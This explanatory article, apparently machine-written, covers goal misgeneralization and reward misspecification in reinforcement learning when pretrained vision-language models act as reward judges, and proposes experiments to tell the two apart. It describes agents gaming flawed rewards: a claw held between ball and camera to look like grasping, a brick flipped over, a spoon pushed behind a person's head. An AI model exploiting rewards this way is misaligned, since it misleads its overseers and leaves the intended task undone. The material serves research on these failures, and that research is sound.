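# Testing which goal an agent learned when a pretrained model supplies the reward

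## What can go wrong when a pretrained model rewards an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workbench, and receives a number, the reward, which is supposed to be high when it does well. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For a long time, a person had to write the rule that computes the reward or label the agent's attempts one by one. In the early 2020s, researchers began to use large existing models for this instead, most of them pretrained on images and text from the internet. A pretrained model used this way acts as a judge, taking in a record of what the agent did and returning a score.

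Using a pretrained model as the judge saves a lot of labour but makes failures harder to trace. If the agent does the wrong thing in a new setting, the judge may have rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, the agent may have learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, or the agent may lack the skill. If the same judge also scores the test, the agent may have done nothing wrong and the judge may have misread the scene.

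### The coin at the end of the level

In a platform game, an agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. The designer wants it to collect a coin, which in every training level happens to lie at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

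The rule that takes an agent from what is on the screen to its next action is its policy. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The coin appears nowhere in this formula. It enters only through the rewards, and in the training levels an agent that heads for the coin collects exactly the same rewards as one that heads for the wall. Collecting the coin is the intended goal. Reaching the wall is a proxy goal, meaning another goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

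"Goal" here means a pattern in behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They don't require the network to represent the goal, let alone desire it.

Suppose the coin is now halfway along the level, on a ledge. The graphics and physics stay the same, but the agent meets situations that never came up in training, so this is a distribution shift. The new level is also a distinguishing environment, because an agent pursuing the coin would now behave differently from one pursuing the wall. Many shifts don't separate the two goals in this way. A new background colour, for example, might make the agent fail without revealing which goal it had learned.

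### How a pretrained model produces a reward

The coin game doesn't need a judge because the game program records exactly when the character touches the coin. Most tasks have no such record, and hand-written substitutes easily go wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes an experiment by Popov and colleagues (2017), who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a judge, the designer can describe the task in a sentence instead of writing a reward rule by hand.

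The simplest kind of judge measures how well a picture matches that sentence. It relies on CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a piece of text. Given a batch of N matching pairs, training pushes the vectors of each true pair to point in similar directions and the vectors of the N² − N false pairings to point apart. To get a reward, the designer writes something like "a game character touching a gold coin" and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

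R(s) = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖),

where g is the vector for the sentence and x is the vector for a picture of the current state s. The closer the match, the nearer the reward comes to 1.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration of rewarding an agent with a pretrained model, which they called VLM-RM. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold poses, each described in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One author watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, and in 64 percent of attempts at putting its hands on its hips. It never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

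The team suspects that the crossed-arms task scored zero because CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, which would be a fault in the reward. They suspect that standing on one leg scored zero because of the robot's round feet, which may make the pose impossible in the simulator however good the reward is. The two zeros therefore probably have different causes, which can't be identified from the scores alone.

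The judge's size and the look of the scene mattered a great deal too. Only the largest of four CLIP models could teach the robot to kneel; the other three produced no successes. With the simulator's original appearance the success rate for kneeling was 36 percent. More realistic textures raised it to 91 percent, and a better camera angle to 100. The team also tried a refinement in which the designer writes a second, neutral sentence ("a humanoid robot"), and the method partly projects the picture's vector onto the line between the two sentences:

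R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(x) + (1 − α)x − g‖²,

with all vectors scaled to length 1. Setting α to 0 gives back the plain cosine, and raising it strips out more of whatever in the picture has nothing to do with the difference between the two sentences. This brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, though nobody can be sure that the line captures everything relevant.

A judge can also give a yes or a no. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got one out of CLIP by comparing the picture with the goal sentence and with a set of other possible goals g′, and turning the similarities into a probability,

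p = exp(x · g / τ) / Σ exp(x · g′ / τ),

where the constant τ sets how sharply the probability favours the best match. The agent received 1 if p passed a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained agents on nothing but this reward, in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. On the side they logged the true outcome from the simulator. The judged reward and the true reward rose together, with a systematic gap between them, and within the training budget the team never saw the true reward fall while the judged one kept climbing.

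A model that generates text can be used more directly, by asking it whether the agent succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) took Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on clips that people had labelled as successes or failures. They then gave it short video clips with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

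The remaining option is to have the judge grade or compare attempts. In RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024), a vision-language model compares two observations and picks the one that better fits the goal, and a separate reward model learns from many such choices. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adapts this method. A common way to learn from such choices is to fit scores r so that the probability of preferring A to B equals exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). When the agent is a language model, the judge usually grades its answers against written criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash checked each answer against about seven yes/no criteria, and the resulting score was used directly as the reward. The mean training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

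Using pretrained models to supply rewards is no longer unusual. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned video judges that score a robot's whole attempt from 1 to 5, and used one to train a real robot. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates nineteen methods that train or grade models against explicit criteria. Researchers are also still developing CLIP rewards. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) uses CLIP to recognise a series of subgoals in order, and adds a check for images unlike those it has examples of.

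### One low score, four explanations

Suppose the coin agent, trained on rewards from a pretrained judge, plays 100 levels in which the coin has moved. The score sheet shows 15 successes.

Reward misspecification means that the reward favours behaviour the designer does not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats it as a matter of degree, the extent to which rewards fail to match the designer's preferences. A judge that compares frames with "a character next to a coin" may reward an agent for standing beside the coin without touching it. An agent that learns to stop just short of the coin has learned exactly what the judge rewarded, and will stop short in the new levels too. Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent whose supervisors wanted it to grab a ball with a claw, but it learned to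 hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

An agent may also learn to run to the wall even though its training reward was correct. This is called goal misgeneralization, where the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as keeping its skills if its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of arbitrary, unoptimized ones. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. This matters here because an agent that cannot reach the ledge might run to the wall whatever it had learned about coins.

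That would be a capability failure, in which the agent lacks the skill, whatever its goal. If no training level required a jump that high, the agent may head for the ledge and fall short every time.

Finally, the agent may have collected 80 coins. The judge gave correct answers when the coin lay against the end wall, but when the coin is on a ledge in front of a busy background, it answers no for most of the pickups, which makes a good agent look bad. The judge can also hide a real failure by giving a false positive. For example, the agent runs past the coin to the wall, and the judge answers yes because the final frame looks like every successful frame from training.

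These problems need different remedies. A wrong reward needs a better judge or prompt, and a missing skill needs more practice. A proxy goal needs different training levels, and more skill may make that problem worse. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, improving the world model only makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

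When a judge supplies the reward, though, a bad reward can be hard to distinguish from a badly learned goal. A judge might respond to the wall rather than the coin. It would make no mistakes in the training levels, because the character reaches the coin and the wall together. Every reward the agent received would be correct, so by the definition above, an agent that runs to the wall has misgeneralized. But the judge is also defective, because it would have rewarded the agent for reaching the wall even if the coin had been elsewhere. The training rewards alone can't settle which description is more useful. That depends on how the judge scores levels the agent never trained on.

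### What a knowledgeable judge might fix

People disagree about how much of this trouble goes away when the judge has learned a lot about what humans mean. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is optimistic. He argues that GPT-4 already separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that people will soon be able to query a successor that handles images and use its answers as a function that identifies good outcomes. Earlier writers on AI risk worried that nobody could write down such a function. Barnett concedes that having one would not make an AI care about the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers he criticises, pressed that point in the comments, arguing that getting what people approve of into a system's preferences is much harder than predicting it accurately.

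Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further than Barnett and argue that language models ease goal misgeneralization as well as reward misspecification. But their argument is about agents that keep their goals in a text file and consult a language model about what to do. Such an agent can read the word "coin", while the platform-game agent receives only pixels and numerical rewards, so it's unclear how much of their argument applies to it.

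The sceptical position, based on those numbers, is that even if the judge is flawless and rewards touching the coin, its rewards cannot favour one goal over the other. For any attempt in the training levels, the coin reward, R_coin, equals R_wall, the reward that a designer who cared only about the wall would have given. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on what Langosco and colleagues call inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to favour, for example, simpler features. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about far more capable systems. They argue that even a model that understands what its developers want does not choose its own goals, because the training algorithm selects them for good performance and for whatever its biases favour.

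This argument is strong for a reward that arrives only at the coin, but weaker for a judge that scores every frame. A CLIP reward may rise whenever the coin comes into view, so that going to the coin and going to the wall earn slightly different rewards, though the difference could just as well favour the wall. A practical reply is that a judge working from a sentence can score levels of every kind without anyone writing a new rule for each, which makes it easier for the designer to scatter the coins. The sceptic can accept that and still attribute any improvement to the scattered coins, provided the judge scores them correctly.

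An experiment could settle the disagreement. It would keep every training level the same, with the coin at the right-hand end, but replace a mediocre judge with an excellent one. If the judge's knowledge shapes the agent's goal, the new agent should go to the coin when the coin is moved. If a better judge improves only the reward, the new agent should run to the wall as the old one did, until someone changes the training levels.

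## How do experiments reveal the learned goal when the reward is known to be right?

In the coin game, the program itself gives the reward, so a low test score has only two possible explanations, a proxy goal or a missing skill. To tell them apart, researchers train the agent in levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to the same behaviour, then test it, with no further training, in levels where they lead to different behaviour. They also check that the agent still has its skills, such as dodging enemies or finding its way through a maze, because an agent that falls into the first pit hasn't shown which goal it was pursuing.

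Correct feedback also leaves the learned goal ambiguous outside games. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent trained on labels that are always right may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels differ only on inputs where the engineer would be wrong.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

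Langosco and colleagues built their tests from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. An agent typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, too many levels for it to succeed by memorising moves. But every training level of the coin game had the coin at the right-hand end, so the variety of levels did not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

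The team then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted a failure of skill when an agent died or got stuck on the training levels, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

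An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so raw success counts are misleading. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even agents that had never met a moved coin in training missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

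The goal the original agent learned instead could have been "run to the wall" or "keep moving right", since both fit the training levels equally well. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "keep moving right".

The training algorithm also includes a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's predictions peaked just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, and neither proxy was the coin.

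The permeable wall shows how much these tests depend on which alternatives the experimenter thinks of. A level designed to distinguish between goals can rule out those that predict the wrong behaviour there, but many others may still fit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this as a general difficulty and asks how anyone can distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it. For example, "move right" and "move right unless the level is very long" predict the same behaviour in every level that isn't very long.

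The next experiment put a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and tried region sizes from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This is not very surprising, because cheese near the corner still rewards the mouse for going that way. A coin that can appear anywhere in the level gives a much clearer signal, which may be why so few randomly placed coins were enough.

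A second maze removed position as a clue. The training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it. This counts as misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the intended goal was to collect yellow things. Both goals would have earned the same reward in training.

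Shape can guide such agents' choices more strongly than colour, as it did in the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on two targets in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pairing. Agents trained on two targets also kept some of their attraction to features of the first.

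Brown and Young also checked whether the agents' choices were consistent with one another. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to some of the pairings predicted with 89.7 percent accuracy which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairings. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about pairs of objects, so this is decent evidence that "goal" is a useful word for what they had learned.

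In the examples so far, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly or almost perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues also built a game with a looser match. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how much reward the agent could earn. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

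### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

In these games anyone can see that the agent is acting purposefully, but Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't rely on watching it. They took one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which asks when it is helpful to describe a system by its goals. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe by its goal or by its mechanism. A mechanical description of a network that plays the board game Go is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

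The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d.

A device is a fixed rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it, and η gives the prior weight of each reward function or device. So p_agt is the probability that a system pursuing some goal would produce τ, and p_dev is the probability that a device would. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent given τ is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). By this definition, a policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its test trajectories.

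Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on scripted trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. One script always took the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. Another imitated a policy that had memorised a single route, so it wandered at random unless it crossed that route. The calculation gave the script with the outdated goal a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, and the wandering script a probability of 0.067. A script that found the real goal wherever it lay also got 0.9999. This is expected because the comparison measures only whether behaviour is goal-directed. The low reward shows that the goal is wrong. To infer which goal it is, one can use Bayes' rule to weight each R in proportion to p(τ | R) η(R).

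This test is clean but hard to use in large environments. It needs a list of possible goals with sensible weights, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the sums quickly become intractable as environments grow. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues also tested their method only in small grids. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues give no formal threshold for the other half of the definition, low reward. In the arcade games, they relied instead on plainer evidence, such as how often the agent died or got stuck.

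Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. In training, a partner often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

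In the test, the researchers replaced the agent's partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and collected penalties, doing far worse than a policy that moves at random, but it still crossed a landscape full of obstacles without trouble. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, an example of a capability failure in the same world. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that the anti-expert result was an unplanned product of earlier work on agents that learn from one another.

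The agent may not satisfy the stricter condition. It can cross the terrain and see that it is losing points, but once its partner is useless, it must also find the right order by trial and error. An agent that has mostly followed others may be poor at that. Briefly fine-tuning it with unhelpful partners would test this directly. If it soon did well, it already had the skill before the tuning.

### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

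Training may fail to remove a proxy goal even when it includes evidence against that goal. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had earned reward for apples in training and never for shields, but too little of its training took place after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved properly.

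*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically which levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Let V(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest V possible in that level. For example, suppose a mouse is meant to reach the cheese, and the proxy is reaching the corner. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can be optimal for the proxy without ever reaching the cheese, and the level is C-distinguishing if the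 reward it misses is greater than C.

Suppose a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and that this share rises to β after training. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, but in practice it stops at one within some ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, some policy meets this standard in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after training, and then falls more than βC short of the best return.

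The proof builds such a policy. Let it follow the proxy everywhere, choosing the harmful way of doing so wherever there is one. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In the others it can lose at most 1 per level, and they make up a share α, so

V(π; training) ≥ best possible V − α.

If 1 percent of the levels are distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so a training run that stops within 0.02 of the best average reward may never correct it. The theorem shows only that such a policy can meet the stopping criterion. Whether training produces one depends on the network and the algorithm.

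Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the proxy for the cheese was the top left corner, and in the second it was a dish that usually sat under the cheese. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in its ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in its distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added 0 and 1 as baselines. The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random from the chosen mixture.

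With domain randomization, agents in the corner maze and the keys maze kept misgeneralizing until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that fixed the coin game is therefore not enough in every environment. The researchers also checked that the agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal. Below these thresholds, the agents still earned high rewards in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy, reaching the corner or the dish or carrying more keys than they could use.

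The dish maze also shows how much these thresholds depend on the experimental setup. The agent receives the maze as a stack of yes/no grids, and the researchers recorded the dish's position in six of them and the cheese's in one, to nudge the agent towards the dish. When the dish and the cheese had one grid each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of α. Longer training helped a little. When training continued past the usual 200 million steps, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing at α = 0.001, but with rarer distinguishing levels, even 1,500 million steps brought limited gains.

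### Letting regret choose the levels

If distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. The difficulty is that the designer may not know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get round this by choosing levels according to the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

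A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is reachable and away from the corner. A program that searches for high-regret levels, called the adversary, will therefore find these levels without being programmed to consider corners. The corresponding training objective is minimax expected regret, which means finding the policy with the lowest expected regret under the worst mixture of levels the adversary could choose.

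Theorem 2 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after training is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture. A policy that pursued the proxy would have regret far above ε once the adversary chose distinguishing levels.

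The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters, because then even the best policy has some regret. An adversary may keep choosing levels with regret that no policy can remove, which gives the agent no incentive to improve on other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) reports that learning stalled too early in such experiments and proposes a refinement that lets it continue.

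Real adversaries also have to find the levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of prioritized level replay, which draws levels from the ordinary mixture and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. They also tested ACCEL, which does the same but also makes small edits to the levels it has kept. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

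Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above α, and the agents improved accordingly. In the corner maze, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed about 10 percent. ACCEL did best when its regret was computed exactly by a program that solved each maze. It was then robust in all three mazes at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. At α = 0 there were no distinguishing levels to amplify, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

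The method failed in the keys maze when it had to estimate regret from experience. The estimate was

highest return ever achieved in the level − current average return.

An agent rarely earns much by luck in a level with ten keys and three chests, so its highest return so far underestimates what is possible. The estimated regret is therefore small, and the adversary skips levels it should collect. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret this way.

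Choosing the levels with the lowest scores requires no estimate of the best possible return, but it did not work as a substitute for methods that use one. In the corner maze, for most values of α, about 80 percent of the levels kept by an adversary using this method were impossible to solve, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

### When a judge supplies the reward in the rare levels

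Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume the reward reliably favours the intended goal in distinguishing levels. This holds by construction in their mazes, since the program gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese. They warn that in practice a reward may be wrong in exactly these corner cases.

This is a serious worry with a pretrained judge because distinguishing levels are, by design, the ones that look different. Suppose the judge responds to the corner rather than the cheese, like the judge that responded to the wall rather than the coin. If 1 percent of the levels are distinguishing, it can give the right reward in the other 99 percent, and a designer who checks a random sample of training levels will probably be satisfied. But in the remaining 1 percent it rewards reaching the corner, so training on those levels does nothing to discourage the proxy goal. Raising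 α to 10 percent would only reward the wrong behaviour more often. Theorem 2 would still hold, but for the goal that the judge rewards.

The judge's errors would also distort the search for levels, because the adversary calculates regret from the same rewards. If the judge gives a mouse full reward for sitting in the corner, the mouse seems to have nothing left to gain there, so the adversary drops the level. If the judge fails to recognise the cheese against an unfamiliar background, no mouse gets any reward in that level, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary drops that level too.

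An occasional false positive causes a different problem because the estimate uses the highest return ever achieved. If the judge wrongly marks one attempt as a success, the level can look promising for the rest of training, and the adversary would then keep sending the agent back to it.

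## How can an experiment separate a bad reward from a badly learned goal?

Suppose a judge supplies the reward in the coin game, and the trained agent runs past a moved coin to the wall. An experimenter can test directly whether the reward caused this failure by training a second agent that differs only in getting the game's own reward. If the second agent also runs past the coin, the failure did not require any mistakes by the judge. If it goes to the coin, something about the judge's reward made the difference.

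That comparison uses only one set of training levels, and changing the levels can change which goal an agent learns. A fuller experiment varies both the reward and the levels, which gives four arms (groups of agents trained in the same way). Two arms train on narrow levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and two train on varied levels, where the coin can be anywhere. In each pair, one arm learns from the judge and the other learns from ground truth, which is the program's record of whether the character touched the coin.

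### Setting up the four arms

The judge has to be the same in both arms of the experiment. The experimenters should fix its weights, its prompt, the form in which it receives the agent's behaviour (including the camera and the number of frames) and any threshold that turns a score into a yes. Methods such as RL-VLM-F train a separate reward model. If that model kept learning while the agents trained, the narrow and varied arms would end up with different rewards. The experimenters can prevent this by finishing the reward model first and using the same copy in both arms. They should also settle the wording of the prompt beforehand, on levels that they won't use for the test.

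The varied levels should differ from the narrow ones only in the feature that separates the two goals. If the backgrounds change along with the coin's position, nobody can tell which change helped. Both sets should contain the same number of levels, and the agents should train on each for the same number of steps.

The two arms in each pair should differ only in the source of the reward. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with robots. They trained some policies on rewards from frozen visual judges and others on ground-truth rewards, using the same initial policy, optimizer and training budget. The initial policy matters because an agent can carry over a goal from earlier training. Brown and Young found that when two successive targets shared a colour or a shape, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

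Differences in reward timing are easy to overlook. A judge that scores every frame gives feedback far more often than a program that rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that supply more frequent reward. If the judge and the program differ in both timing and accuracy, either could explain a difference in the results. The simplest fix is to have each give one yes or no at the end of an attempt.

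### Scoring each agent with the other's reward

A matching arm also allows a quick test of whether the reward or the training algorithm is at fault. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch. They fitted their reward to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts, rather than using a pretrained judge, and generated those comparisons from the true reward. They then trained some agents on the fitted reward and others on the true one.

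The fitted reward looked excellent before anyone trained an agent on it, picking the better of two new attempts 93 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the task. But agents trained on it succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts at reaching, 60 percent at feeding and 1 percent at scratching. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded in 83, 99 and 97 percent.

Tien and colleagues then scored both groups with both rewards. In the feeding task, the agents trained on the fitted reward averaged 277 on that reward, and the agents trained on the true reward averaged 124. On the true reward, the first group averaged −27 and the second 129. So the training algorithm had worked, in the sense that it found behaviour that scored higher on the fitted reward than competent feeding did. If the competent agents had instead scored higher on the fitted reward, the training algorithm would have failed to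 find behaviour that was both better at the task and more highly rewarded.

The cause was a gap in the examples, most of which showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The fitted reward therefore depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have depended on the distance between them. As a result, the reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

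Anyone who has trained matching arms with a pretrained judge can run this test with almost no extra work. It works less well on the narrow coin levels, because both goals earn full reward there and the difference appears only in the held-out levels.

### Testing the agents

Before seeing any trained agent, the experimenters should choose the held-out levels, often called probes, and write down what counts as success and what each candidate goal predicts. Otherwise they can easily keep adding levels until one arm looks good. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) includes experimenter bias among the problems a sound experiment must address.

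Good probes change one thing at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their agents on 122 mazes with identical walls and the same starting position for the mouse, so that only the position of the cheese differed. It also helps to count separately the attempts in which the agent reaches none of the possible goals. Brown and Young, for example, recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

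Ground truth should decide whether each attempt succeeded. The experimenters should record the judge's verdicts too, but as something to compare with the truth. (Where no ground truth exists, they have to label attempts by hand or correct the judge's scores statistically, which is a problem of its own.)

Experimenters need to test separately whether the agent has the skills that the test levels require. Suppose some test levels put the coin on a high ledge. Experimenters can add a level where the only route to the wall crosses the same kind of ledge and the coin is at the end, as in training. An agent that can make the jump will make it there, whether its goal is the coin or the wall. Experimenters also need to know the highest achievable score. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test mazes had no solution, so they used the return of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as a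 guide to the highest return they could expect.

Finally, the unit of replication is the training run. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds can produce agents that behave quite differently, and testing one agent on thousands of levels gives no information about that. If each of R runs faces n test levels, the variance of an arm's average success rate is roughly

s²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn),

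where s is the standard deviation between runs and p is the success rate. Take s to be 15 percentage points and p to be 50 percent. With three runs and 100 test levels each, the standard error is 9.1 points. Raising the number of levels to 10,000 brings it down only to 8.7, whereas raising the number of runs to twelve halves it.

Having few runs also limits what a significance test can show. A permutation test measures how often randomly dividing the runs into two arms would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, even if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other. With five runs per arm, it can fall to 2/252, or 0.008. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives guidelines for choosing the number of runs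 in advance.

Published results often rest on fewer training runs than they seem to. Rocamonde and colleagues measured the success rate for each of the humanoid robot's poses over 100 attempts, all by a single agent, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. The 100 percent success rate for kneeling therefore shows that training can succeed, but not how often it does. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training recipe, but argue that their many similar recipes serve much the same purpose as repeated runs.

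### Four possible results on a probe

Each attempt at a probe raises two questions, whether the agent met the intended goal and whether the judge approves.

| | Judge approves | Judge disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal met | The agent succeeds and the judge recognises it | The agent succeeds and the judge misses it |
| Intended goal not met | The judge gives a false positive; the agent may have learned the judge's error, or a proxy goal that the judge never wrongly rewarded in training | The agent fails by the judge's standard too, because of a proxy goal or a missing skill |

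When the agent collects the coin and the judge approves, nothing has gone wrong, though some of these successes may be luck. The rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin gives a baseline for lucky successes.

If the agent collects the coin and the judge gives no reward, the fault is in the judge. If an agent trained with that judge keeps collecting coins the judge would not reward, it has probably not learned the judge's peculiarities.

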